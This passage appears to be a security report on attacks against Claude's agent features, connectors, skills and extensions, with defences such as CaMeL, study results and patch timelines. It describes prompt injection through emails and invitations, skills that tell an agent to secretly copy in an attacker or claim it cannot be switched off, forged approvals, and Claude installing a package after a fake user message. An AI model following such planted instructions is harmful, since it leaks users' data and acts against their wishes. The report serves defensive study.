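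The instructions, like other pasted text, came from the user, so Anthropic's model-based defences had no departure from the user's wishes to detect. An approval prompt might not have helped much either, because the employee already believed the task was legitimate. Anthropic argues that a human contractor would have made the same mistake.

The remedy is to keep the credentials out of the agent's reach and to block the transfer whatever the reason for it. Auto mode, which launched after the exercise, now also has a rule against ever approving the sending of secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks. This is an improvement because the rule doesn't depend on the user's intentions. However, the classifier still has to recognise that a transfer contains secrets, while a network block works regardless of what the data contains.

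### Deciding the steps before reading the mail

The products described so far let the model read outside text and then decide what to do next. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, makes the plan before reading any outside text. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to have one model plan and another, without any tools, read untrusted text.

Applied to the Friday meeting, it would work like this:

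1. A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails or events. It writes a short program that finds the meeting, looks for a free time, moves the event and emails the client.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the calendar results without showing them to the planning model.
3. If a step requires understanding text, such as working out which attendee is the client, the second model reads the event and returns an answer. It cannot call a tool.
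4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each action, it checks the data against the company's rules.

Planted text in the invitation can't add a step, because the program is already complete. It could still make the second model return the wrong email address, so the design also needs the rules in step 4. But the client's real address comes from the same invitation, so a rule against emailing addresses from untrusted text would block the message the user wanted unless the system asked the user first.

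According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as handling email and making payments, with comparable performance on the tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested it with five models in systems where several agents work together. There, however, CaMeL lowered the success rate on 112 professional tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

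To measure security, they adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Almost all of that improvement came from two older models:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

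CaMeL seems a poor trade-off for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, on these numbers, because it lowers usefulness by 13 points and stops at most 1.5% of attacks. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the absence of successful attacks on GPT-5.5 may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and that stronger, adaptive ones have succeeded against every leading model tested elsewhere. CaMeL's protection against added steps doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is, so it matters more to a bank facing a determined attacker than to someone who wants help with a calendar.

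Part of the loss in usefulness comes from having to plan without seeing any tool results. The planning model needs a description of the form each tool's results will take, which the researchers had to add to the tool descriptions. A request like "please deal with this" can't be planned in advance, because the necessary steps are in the email, which the planning model isn't allowed to read.

The protection can also fail when one agent passes data to another. In one test where each agent used CaMeL correctly, a coordinating agent included the contents of a database in its instructions to a second agent. The second agent treated the whole message as trusted, including text that an attacker had planted in the database, and sent job applicants' details to an outsider. When the researchers sent instructions and data separately, no attacks succeeded, but usefulness fell by another 3.2 points on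 average.

CaMeL checks its rules one action at a time while the program runs, so it might move the Friday meeting before a rule blocks the email to the client. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before the first tool call and, if it finds a violation, sends the program back to the planning model for correction. It can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before a computer is disconnected from the network. Because it simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans, and checks that depend on actual data still have to wait until the program runs.

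Planning ahead is hardest when the agent uses a screen. A "send email" tool has a clear purpose, but the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare in advance for many possible screens. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo tasks. Even so, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer use.

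A misleading screen can also make such an agent take the wrong branch of its own plan. For instance, if the plan includes closing a cookie notice, an advertisement made to look like one can get the agent to click on it. Foerster and colleagues tried to prevent this by comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and by asking a second model to confirm what the first one saw. They found ways around both checks, and they expect any defence against this kind of deception to remain probabilistic.

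## What happens when an honest extension has a flaw?

A programming mistake in an extension can make an agent do something it didn't intend, much as a misleading screen can make it click on the wrong thing. A user may approve a request to open a web page without knowing that the tool can also run a command, because nothing in the approval prompt or the tool's description indicates this.

### Why an old kind of mistake does more damage here

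Until August 2025, three of Anthropic's own desktop extensions were vulnerable to command injection, one of the oldest and best-understood kinds of software flaw. Each extension put text it received, such as a web address, straight into a script that the computer then ran, without checking for characters that could turn the text into a command. The extensions connected Claude to the Chrome browser, iMessage and Apple Notes. People had downloaded them more than 350,000 times, according to Koi Security, which found the flaws and sells protection against risky extensions.

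The same mistake might matter little in an ordinary program where only the user can enter the web address, because an attacker would have to persuade the user to enter a malicious one. But Claude fills in the address itself and may take it from a page it found while answering an unrelated question. Anyone who can get a page into Claude's search results can therefore influence what the extension receives.

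Desktop extensions can also do far more than their purpose requires. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* points out that they have no sandbox, unlike Chrome's extensions. A flaw in a tool for opening web pages could therefore expose passwords and keys unrelated to browsing.

Anthropic rated the flaws 8.9 out of 10 for severity and fixed them by making the extensions treat such text only as text. No similar fix was possible in LayerX's calendar demonstration, because the extension that ran the code was built to run code.

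A server can check its own inputs instead of relying on the agent to send sensible ones. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) lists the lack of such checks among six common mistakes by developers. Hao and Tan built test servers for email, documents and cryptocurrency. After they added protections, their checker found 16 problems instead of 27. But two of the six mistakes don't show up in a server's description of its tools: passing one tool's output to another without checking it, and letting text in an image influence an action. To find these, a reviewer has to record what the agent does with the tools.

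### Flaws that take effect before anyone can refuse

Some flaws bypass the model completely. In June 2025 Anthropic fixed one in the extension that links Claude Code to code editors such as Visual Studio Code. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-52882. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) explains that the extension ran an MCP server on the developer's computer and accepted connections without checking who was connecting. Only programs on the same computer could reach the server, but these included the web browser, so any website the developer visited could connect. The site could then read local files and run code in notebooks (documents that mix text and code) inside the editor.

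The flaw had a severity score of 8.8. Training Claude to resist hidden instructions would not have helped, because the website called the tools directly. The fixed version requires a secret token from anything that connects, and Anthropic withdrew the vulnerable versions from the extension stores. The extension was set to update automatically, but developers had to restart their editor for the fix to take effect.

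Three other flaws, in Claude Code itself, took effect before the user had made any decision. When someone opens a new project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder, but Anthropic explains that the program used to read the project's settings before asking. In the most direct case, those settings contained a hook, which ran a command automatically. A careful developer relies on the trust question when reviewing a stranger's project, but opening the project could run the stranger's command before the developer answered.

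Outsiders reported these flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it processes the project's settings. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project and receiving connections from the same computer as cautiously as requests from the internet. Following that advice would have prevented the editor flaw too.

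### One weak boundary in Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome has to distinguish its user's instructions from messages sent by other software in the browser. Between December 2025 and May 2026, researchers reported three ways to get around this distinction. The second and third each worked despite the fix for the one before.

Koi Security reported the first. The extension accepted instructions from any web address ending in claude.ai. One of these addresses hosted a CAPTCHA (a test for telling people from bots) made by Arkose Labs, and an old version of the CAPTCHA also had a flaw. Together, the two flaws let any website give Claude instructions as if the user had typed them, without a click or a permission prompt. Koi showed that an attacker could use them to steal lasting access to a Google account. The extension had more than 3 million users. In January 2026 Anthropic restricted the extension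 to messages from the main claude.ai address, and Arkose Labs fixed its flaw in February.

Koi describes a demonstration and doesn't report any attack on real users. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) nevertheless cites this case as evidence that attackers are already exploiting such weaknesses.

In April 2026 LayerX found that the main address, claude.ai, wasn't safe either. Other browser extensions can run scripts there, and Claude's extension did not check which script was sending a message. According to LayerX, even an extension with no special permissions could give Claude instructions. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension* reports that in tests LayerX shared private Google Drive files with outsiders, sent email as the user and copied private source code. Anthropic's update of 6 May added approval steps for some actions,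 but CyberInsider reports that LayerX could still get past them through the mode in which Claude acts without asking.

Anthropic had also stopped other software from sending Claude arbitrary text and limited it to starting nine preset tasks, three of which read the user's email, latest Google document or calendar. The Hacker News (2026) calls the list of tasks "a real improvement", and it is, because an attacker can no longer write the instructions. But on 21 May the security firm Manifold Security reported that Claude's extension did not check whether a person or a script had made the click that started a task. In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 in that mode and 9.6 for users who let Claude act without asking.

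Manifold found a second flaw, a setting that could start the extension with its permission checks off. Outsiders could not reach it directly, but another bug might expose it. Anthropic did not treat it as a vulnerability, because only the extension itself uses the setting, for tasks the user has asked it to run unattended.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has since fixed these flaws. It closed Manifold's report about clicks because LayerX's earlier report, which "remains open pending a complete fix", already covered the underlying problem. In mid-July The Hacker News examined the then-current version of the extension and found that both of Manifold's flaws remained. In September, Borah (2026) wrote in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks* that the bugs found by Koi and LayerX were closed, but he gave no source and did not mention Manifold's.

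Paid subscribers could use the extension as a beta in July, and Anthropic made it generally available in August. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the extension's defences against prompt injection but mentions none of these flaws. With the same release, auto mode's classifier replaced the user's approval of every action by default. That approval had been the main protection against a forged click in July, so if the flaw is still there, protection is now weaker by default. Anthropic has not published a test of how well the classifier handles such cases.

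### When the attacker can press "Allow"

A related flaw in Dispatch, a Claude feature for sending tasks from a phone to the desktop app, was still open in November. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports that Forever Security, which sells computer protection, found that Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on the Claude website. A hostile browser extension running on that site could therefore instruct Claude on the user's computer. The approval prompts appeared on the same page, so the extension could approve them itself.

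In Forever Security's test, Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar software package, then installed it after another message that appeared to come from its user. The approval prompt is useless in this case because the user never gets to decide, which is a different problem from approval fatigue.

The researchers reported no real-world attacks, and the attack they describe works only if the user has turned on Dispatch and has the desktop app open. But a single personal account can connect a home computer to a work laptop, and Forever Security says it has found such accounts on its customers' work computers.

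Anthropic accepted the report in May and closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had found itself. In October it told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. In early November the researchers said the flaw could still be exploited. According to Dispatch's help page, the feature was closed to new users, but existing ones could keep using it "for now". Retiring Dispatch would end this flaw, but Forever Security says Claude Code's remote control feature and Cowork sessions allow the same attack. Forever Security has not yet published a test of either.

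### How common are flaws in MCP servers?

Researchers examine Anthropic's products closely because many people use them, but most MCP servers get far less attention. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched servers from nine registries for one kind of flaw, in which a tool can be made to reach files outside the area its job requires. They covered fewer servers at each stage of the study.

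| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Servers catalogued | 21,097 |
| Local open-source servers the researchers tried to start | 7,222 |
| Servers sorted by function | 4,806 |
| Servers with results from the code analysis | 4,292 |
| Servers flagged for a possible flaw | 2,818 |
| Flaws confirmed by running the tool | 150 |

A language model read the code of the MCP servers and marked places that looked dangerous. It flagged 66% of the servers analysed, but some of the marked places could not have given an attacker the contents of a file, so the figure doesn't show that two-thirds of MCP servers are vulnerable.

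To confirm a flaw, Huang and colleagues planted fake passwords outside the area a tool should be able to reach, then ran three tests. First, an attack on the tool had to work without a sandbox, usually by returning a fake password. Second, a normal request had to work inside a sandbox that allowed access only to the files the tool needed. Third, the same attack had to fail inside that sandbox.

The 150 confirmed flaws don't show what share of servers has a flaw either, though they do show that such flaws are easy to find across many servers. Each flaw is in one tool, and a server can have several. The researchers tested only selected candidates, and they looked mainly for tools that reveal files, so they could have missed tools that delete or alter them. They also used a language model to help decide which files each tool should be able to reach, and nobody measured how often it was right.

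The results also provide little evidence about Claude's remote connectors, because the study excluded servers hosted by someone else. A single registry supplied 84% of the servers that started.

Huang and colleagues found that 16.4% of the servers they categorized can handle files even though that isn't their main purpose. Many of these servers may have a good reason to do so, such as saving their own settings, so the researchers use the figure only to decide where to look.

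Another figure, that 43% of MCP servers are open to command injection, appears to come from a March 2025 blog post by Equixly, which sells security testing for software interfaces. Equixly tested some popular servers but did not say how many. The figure can't describe the connectors in Claude's directory, which opened that July, and it is too old and too vague to serve as a rate for MCP servers today.

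In about a quarter of the confirmed cases (38 of 150), the server checked file locations, but the check could be bypassed. Most of the others probably had no check. Huang and colleagues note that the standard MCP library for TypeScript, a widely used programming language, has no built-in function for keeping a tool inside its folder, so each developer has to write one. Adding one to the library would probably prevent more flaws than reporting them to one developer at a time.

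### What a patch leaves in place

The study also describes two flaws in Anthropic's server for Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code. One tool could turn any folder into a Git project, and another could add files from outside the project. Either flaw could give Claude the user's private keys as ordinary output. Anthropic removed the first tool and fixed the second by having it use Git's command-line program, which refuses files from outside the project.

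Those patches fixed two bugs but did not reduce what the server can access. A local server still runs with its user's file permissions, so the repaired Git server can presumably read the same private keys as before, and a third bug could expose them again.

Borah makes this distinction for Claude in Chrome, arguing that vendors fix bugs but no patch changes the authority an agent has while it works. He works for Akto, which sells security for AI agents, so he has an interest in problems that patches don't solve. Still, the argument holds for any program that acts inside its user's accounts. His examples include PleaseFix, a set of attacks that researchers presented in August 2026 against five browsers and browser extensions with AI agents. In one attack, Claude in Chrome was asked to summarise an inbox, and an email with hidden instructions led it to leak Gmail messages and share the user's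 Google Drive, using accounts the user had already logged in to.

When Anthropic fixed the flaw Koi found, fewer people could misuse the extension, though its authority stayed the same. Before the fix, any website could take control of the extension, which had 3 million users. Afterwards, an attacker needed another way in, such as a hostile browser extension or text that could fool the model. Borah therefore goes too far in claiming that two rounds of patches in 2026 brought "no reduction in exposure".

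Reducing an extension's authority also limits the damage from bugs that nobody has found yet. In the study of MCP servers, the sandbox stopped the attack in all 150 confirmed cases and still allowed a normal request. That is encouraging, but it isn't a 100% success rate, because the researchers counted a flaw as confirmed only if the sandbox passed both tests. They don't say how often a sandbox broke a tool or let an attack through.

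Some access can't be removed without defeating the product's purpose. A Git server rarely needs to read private keys, so a narrow sandbox barely limits what it can usefully do. But people install Claude in Chrome so that it can use the sites where they are logged in, and blocking those sites makes it less useful.

### How quickly do fixes arrive?

The table shows what Anthropic or the researchers have published about each Claude case. It also includes MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers, with dates from Datadog Security Labs.

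| Flaw | Cause | Known reach | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Inspector | Websites could send it requests | No figure | 26 March 2025 | 13 June 2025 (79 days) |
| Claude Code's editor extension | No check on who was connecting | No figure | No date | 23 June 2025 |
| Three desktop extensions | Text could become a command | Over 350,000 downloads | 3 July 2025 | 28 August 2025 (56 days) |
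| Claude Code, three flaws | Project settings read before the trust question | No figure | Mid-2025 to January 2026 | Yes, but no dates |
| Claude in Chrome (Koi) | Accepted every address ending in claude.ai | Over 3 million users | 26 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 (20 days) |
| Claude in Chrome (LayerX) | No check on which script was sending | Users with a hostile browser extension | 27 April 2026 | Partly, on 6 May 2026 (9 days) |
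| Dispatch | Accepted ordinary web sessions | Dispatch users with a hostile browser extension | 14 May 2026 | Not by early November |
| Claude in Chrome (Manifold) | No check for forged clicks | Users with a hostile browser extension | 21 May 2026 | Not by 14 July |

Where both dates are known, Anthropic's complete fixes took between 20 and 79 days. The quick fixes mostly corrected a single mistake, such as an overly broad list of addresses. The flaws that stayed open longest concern how Claude's products decide that a message comes from the user. They are probably harder to fix because the website, the browser extension and the desktop app all have to change how they communicate. But Manifold proposed a one-line fix for forged clicks, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why that flaw was still open eight versions later.

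A fair comparison with community-made servers isn't possible yet. Huang and colleagues reported 13 findings from their study, and a fix or catalogue number was still pending for most of them when they finished the paper. But they don't say when they sent the reports, so some developers may have had months to respond and others only days. The published Claude cases may also overrepresent fixed flaws, because researchers often wait for a fix before they publish.

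Anthropic has a clear advantage over volunteer developers in getting fixes to users. It could withdraw every vulnerable version of its editor extension and rely on automatic updates to deliver the new one. After fixing Claude in Chrome, it reopened Koi's report because people with older versions would stay exposed until Arkose Labs repaired the CAPTCHA. A volunteer who publishes a server on GitHub can release a fix there but usually can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. If the volunteer has abandoned the project, users may have to repair the server themselves or uninstall it.

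## What happens when the extension itself is malicious?

A volunteer who abandons a flawed server usually means no harm. Other people publish extensions to steal passwords or take control of someone's agent. Open registries make this easy because many automatically collect skills from public GitHub repositories without reviewing them.

### Harmful code and harmful instructions

A malicious extension can contain ordinary malware, such as a script that copies the user's passwords to an attacker's server. It can also contain harmful instructions, which the model reads and follows using the tools it already has.

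Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found examples of both. A skill called "math-calculator" had a script that gave a stranger remote control of the computer. The instructions in an email skill directed the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of outgoing messages and not to mention this.

Ordinary malware scanners look for the first kind by comparing files with known malware, or by running a program and recording what it does. But an instruction to copy someone in on every email is an English sentence, and a company might write the same one to keep its own archive. The instruction does harm only when a model with access to the user's mailbox follows it. To catch it, a scanner would have to work out what an agent would do after reading it, and whether the user would want that.

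Some malicious skills include instructions for the agent to download a program and run it. A scanner that checks the skill's files will find no malware, because the program is still on the attacker's server, where the attacker can also replace it later.

Liu and colleagues labelled 632 harmful elements in the malicious skills they found. Of these, 532 (84.2%) were in the skill's main instruction file and 8.5% were in scripts. Only 209 of the 632 were attempts to manipulate the model, so at least 323 of the elements in instruction files, more than half, were something else, such as directions to download outside code or collect passwords.

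The way people approve skills makes either kind of attack easier. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks showed that a skill for making GIFs could download and run ransomware. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Agent Skills in the Wild* to explain what they call the "consent gap". The user approves a skill once, based on its description, and the skill can then read files, download code and open network connections without asking again.

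### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026, about three months after Anthropic introduced the format. The skills came from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, then the two largest community registries, which list skills for Claude Code and for OpenAI's and Google's coding agents.

The researchers searched the scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, including hidden code and access to passwords, and had a language model read the instructions. This left 4,287 skills. They ran each one in a sealed container for up to 60 seconds, with fake passwords and keys as bait, and recorded its network connections and file access. Of these skills, 762 behaved suspiciously, for instance by sending the fake passwords to an outside server. Two researchers then examined those by hand and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both agreed.

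| Stage | skills.rest | skillsmp.com | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills collected | 25,187 | 73,193 | 98,380 |
| Suspicious on inspection | 814 | 3,473 | 4,287 |
| Suspicious when run | No figure | No figure | 762 |
| Confirmed malicious | 21 | 136 | 157 |

Most of the 605 skills that the reviewers cleared at the last stage were legitimate tools whose behaviour looked suspicious, such as password managers and programs that test a company's defences. Without the manual review, the study would have reported nearly five times as many malicious skills.

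A single attacker published 85 of the 157 malicious skills, or 54.1%. Each of the 85 imitated a different brand, but all contained the same 26 lines. In those lines, the attacker assured users that the skill never transmitted their credentials, while the skill installed code from the attacker's server.

In 115 of the 157 skills, the researchers found at least one capability that nobody could have inferred from the public description. The other 42 had no such hidden capabilities, so a user who read their documentation carefully might have been suspicious. Few users would have spotted the smallest attack in the collection, though. Someone had copied a legitimate 484-line skill for making presentations and added three lines that made the agent run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to a stranger.

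Liu and colleagues reported all 157 skills to the registries. By the time they submitted the paper, 147 were gone, and the registries have since removed or delisted the rest. The response was good, but the skills had already been available for up to three months. Delisting a skill also doesn't delete it from the computers of people who installed it, and it may remain on GitHub.

### Data thieves and agent hijackers

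The researchers divide most of the malicious skills into two types. The 110 "data thieves" download and run outside code, typically to collect passwords and keys and send them away. The 16 "agent hijackers" try to override the agent's rules or the user's instructions. They include the email skill with the hidden recipient and a skill that called itself a tool for making AI truthful and declared that the agent could not switch it off. Eight skills fit both types.

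Six of the remaining 23 attacked the agent's own software. One routed everything the user sent to Claude through the attacker's server and replaced Claude with a different model. Another used Claude Code's hooks to send copies of the agent's tool results to outsiders.

The researchers found that skills which download code rarely also try to override the agent's rules, and concluded that attackers follow two distinct strategies that need separate defences. The advice is sound, because a program that watches for suspicious network traffic won't detect a manipulative sentence. But the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because at least 83 of the 118 skills that download code came from the one prolific actor, and copies of a single template aren't independent evidence of how attackers in general behave. Without that actor, at most 35 data thieves would remain, so their large majority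 mostly reflects the output of one person or group.

The method was also better suited to finding thieves, so the study probably missed more hijackers than thieves. A skill reached manual review only if it did something visible when it ran, such as contacting an undocumented server or trying to gain administrator rights. An instruction to add a hidden recipient to emails does nothing visible unless a model follows it and has a mailbox to use.

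### How many did the study miss?

The researchers reviewed a sample of 413 skills that had looked suspicious but that they had not confirmed as malicious. They judged 1.9% of these, about eight, to be attacks that would have become apparent only after several sessions. If the sample is typical, there were about 80 such attacks among all the unconfirmed skills, which would raise the total from 157 to nearly 240.

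A much larger group, 93.2% of the sample, is harder to interpret because these skills contain code that waits for some condition which never arose during the 60-second test. Liu and colleagues rightly treat this as a sign that 157 malicious skills is a lower bound, but legitimate programs also contain code that runs only on certain days or when a certain file exists. If every one of these skills were malicious, the share of malicious skills in the registries would rise from 0.16% to about 4%. The true share is probably much closer to 0.16%, though the study's data can't confirm this.

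The sample also came only from skills that had already looked suspicious, so it provides no information about attacks among the other 94,093, which matched none of the 14 patterns. Some malicious skills may also have detected the test container and run harmlessly in it.

The study didn't cover private skills, the vendors' own curated collections or MCP servers, so its results don't apply to the connectors in Claude's directory. The results are also nearly a year old. When the researchers looked again later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills in the registries, or about 1.2 million. If 0.16% of those were malicious, there would be roughly 2,000 malicious skills, but nobody has repeated the full analysis.

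### The ClawHub campaign

The worst result for any registry was at ClawHub, the open registry for OpenClaw, a free AI agent that people run on their own computers. In early February 2026 Koi Security, the firm that later reported one of the flaws in Claude in Chrome, examined 2,857 skills there and judged 341 malicious.

Koi attributed 335 of the 341 skills to a single campaign. These skills looked useful, but their instructions listed another program that the user had to install first. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware was never in the skill's own files, so a scan of only those files would have found just what looked like installation advice.

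Criminals kept using ClawHub after that campaign became public. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June on a new batch of malicious skills that included two programs for stealing data from Macs.

### Why the rates run from 0.16% to 26.1%

Four counts of bad skills appeared within a few months of each other, and the largest is more than 150 times the smallest. One came from Snyk, which sells software security tools and so, like Koi, has a commercial interest in the subject.

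| Who counted | Registries | When | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | January 2026 | Skills that behaved harmfully and that two reviewers judged malicious | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |
| Snyk | ClawHub, skills.sh | February 2026 | Skills with a confirmed malicious payload | 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) |
| Koi Security | ClawHub | February 2026 | Skills that Koi judged malicious | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) |
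| Liu, Wang and colleagues | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | December 2025 | Skills with at least one risky pattern, whether deliberate or careless | 8,126 of 31,132 (26.1%) |

ClawHub's small size explains most of the gap between 0.16% and 11.9%, because one busy attacker could fill a tenth of the registry. The same 335 skills would have made up about 0.3% of the January collection. Without that campaign, Koi's figure falls to 6 of 2,522 skills, or 0.24%. Without the actor with 85 skills, the January figure falls to 0.07%. These two rates are similar enough that I would not conclude much from the difference.

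The measured rate of malicious skills also depends on the date, because it can fall sharply within days of a registry clean-up. Snyk and Koi both looked at ClawHub in February, but Snyk's rate is about a sixth of Koi's. Snyk included skills from a second registry, and ClawHub may already have removed some of the campaign's skills when Snyk collected its data.

The 26.1% differs mainly because of how Liu, Wang and colleagues defined "vulnerability". They included deliberate attacks, careless programming and anything that could be dangerous if misused, and they write that their method can't reliably distinguish these. A skill could count because it asked for more permissions than it needed, or because it didn't specify an exact version of other software it used. Among skills for security testing, which do alarming things by design, 67.4% had at least one such pattern. News reports that present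 the 26.1% as a share of malicious skills are therefore wrong.

The same paper also found that 5.2% of skills, or about 1,600, had severe patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". This lower figure seems more comparable, but most of the 1,600 were probably not attacks. A month later, several of the same researchers examined three times as many skills from the same two registries and confirmed only 157 attacks, though they surely missed some.

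None of the four rates measures a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, because people don't choose skills at random. They look for popular ones, and attackers know this. In August 2026 Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for AI agents, reported that attackers had cloned existing skills and later added code that steals credentials. One family of clones had 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Not every download necessarily led to a theft, and some copies may predate the harmful code. Still, even a rate of 0.16% could expose many users if the few malicious skills are among the most downloaded.

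### Fake skills on GitHub

In late November 2026, the security company AIR Security disclosed a campaign that used the same approach. Since July, an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills and plugins for Claude Code, including ponytail, agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills. The copies kept the originals' functions (IT之家, *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷*, 2026), so users had little reason to suspect them.

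The harmful part was ordinary Windows malware. Each copy included a genuine, digitally signed updater from the text editor Notepad++, which loaded a malicious file the attacker had placed beside it. The result was MopsStealer, which can download further tools for stealing passwords and survives a restart. So even harmful code can be hard for scanners to catch. One fake skill was still listed on skills.sh on 26 November with three passed security audits, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026).

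AIR counted 487 public GitHub repositories containing the malicious files. This number needs some care:

- 413 were forks, which are copies that GitHub users make of someone else's repository;
- 51 belonged to a fake PC version of the video game *GTA VI*;
- 20 were real developers' repositories, which the attacker had altered using a stolen GitHub token;
- 3 offered fraudulent AI desktop applications.

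The attacker therefore did not break into 487 projects, as IT之家's headline might suggest. Of the repositories, 51 had nothing to do with skills. The figure of 487 also does not show how many computers the malware infected. Five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars between them (a star is GitHub's equivalent of a "like"), but the researchers suspect that someone inflated the count to make the repositories look trustworthy.

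Forks make malware slow to remove from GitHub. The attacker's original account is gone, but the 413 forks remain, and somebody has to find and take down each one separately. Some of their owners may not know that they copied malware.

### The altered Claude Code extension in Cursor

On 29 October 2026, some users of the AI code editor Cursor received malware even though, unlike the people who installed the fake skills, they had chosen the right publisher. They requested Anthropic's Claude Code extension from Cursor's marketplace, under its usual name, and got a copy that an attacker had altered.

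According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the altered copy was available for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time. At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions in that time. The extension collected details about the computer, including the user's name and email address, and sent them to the attacker. It also tried to install a backdoor that would let the attacker log in remotely and would restart if the connection dropped.

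The backdoor mostly failed. It needed to switch on the computer's remote login service, which requires administrator rights that the extension lacked on most machines. Cursor says this step could succeed only in the highly unusual case where someone had started the editor with administrator rights. The attacker's code also contained errors. But the extension still added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in, and it left behind scripts that kept running after the user uninstalled it. Cursor published tools for removing them and had the attacker's server taken offline.

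Malicious code in an editor can usually read source code and saved passwords, but this code took the names of environment variables, not their contents. The attacker's aims and poor execution seem to have limited the damage more than any protection in the editor did.

### How the copy got there

Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traced the attack to Fireworks, a company that provides computing services for AI. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to some stored data. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy records of coding sessions, a few of which contained passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to get into several of Cursor's internal tools and found more credentials there. One of those credentials gave access to the cache from which Cursor's marketplace delivers extensions, and the attacker put the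 altered copies in that cache.

Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions from Open VSX, a public registry, but the malware was never in Open VSX. Even a perfect review of every extension submitted there would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker replaced the file afterward. Anthropic hadn't published the altered copy either, and an Anthropic employee said the versions in the company's official channels were safe, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026).

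Updating promptly during those 11 hours also put developers at greater risk than waiting did. In 2025, though, Anthropic had rightly relied on automatic updates to fix a flaw in the same extension.

### What Cursor has not explained

Cursor's account describes the company's discovery of the intrusion before it describes the attack on the marketplace, but doesn't date the discovery. If the events happened in that order, Cursor had already begun revoking credentials when the attacker used one that still worked. Cursor also doesn't explain why its systems delivered a file that differed from the original in Open VSX, or why it took 11 hours to find out.

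The number of victims is also uncertain. Up to 5,000 people may have received the altered copy, and Cursor hasn't published how many ran it. The first notice named only version 2.1.313 and reported no evidence that other versions were affected. Cursor later added version 2.1.312, so someone with that version who read the notice on the first day could have wrongly concluded that they were safe.

It is also unclear who did it. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks suffered two breaches in October. Investigators attributed the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, to a well-known criminal group that is after money. The other began on 23 October at a company that hosted some of Fireworks' machines. Cursor doesn't say which breach exposed its key or name an attacker.

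News reports accurately described the incident as a malicious Claude Code extension, but the description is easy to misread. The extension adds Claude Code to a code editor. Unlike a connector or skill, it doesn't add tools or instructions to the model. The attacker's code ran as part of the editor, without Claude having to read it or approve any action, so even a model that resisted every hidden instruction wouldn't have prevented the attack. The attacker could have done the same with any other popular extension in Cursor's marketplace.

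## Can marketplaces keep dangerous extensions out?

The attack on Cursor's marketplace bypassed review. Usually, an attacker publishes a malicious extension and hopes nobody notices. Marketplaces try to catch such extensions with written rules, automatic scans and, for some listings, a human reviewer.

### What Anthropic checks before it lists an extension

Everything in Claude's directory must follow a common Anthropic policy, which bans hidden or encoded instructions, as well as software that reads Claude's memory or chat history, transfers money or exists mainly to advertise. Anthropic relies partly on the developers' word, since its directory terms require them to warrant that their software complies.

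Connectors must also follow rules on tool design. Anthropic rejects catch-all tools that can both read and write, and developers must label each tool as read-only or as one that changes or deletes data. Claude can use these labels to decide when to ask for approval, so a wrong label could mean the user never gets a prompt. The rules apply to every connector, but a reviewer tries out each tool only before granting the Verified label. Community connectors get an automatic scan for policy compliance. The connector's code stays on the developer's server, so the scan presumably can't read it.

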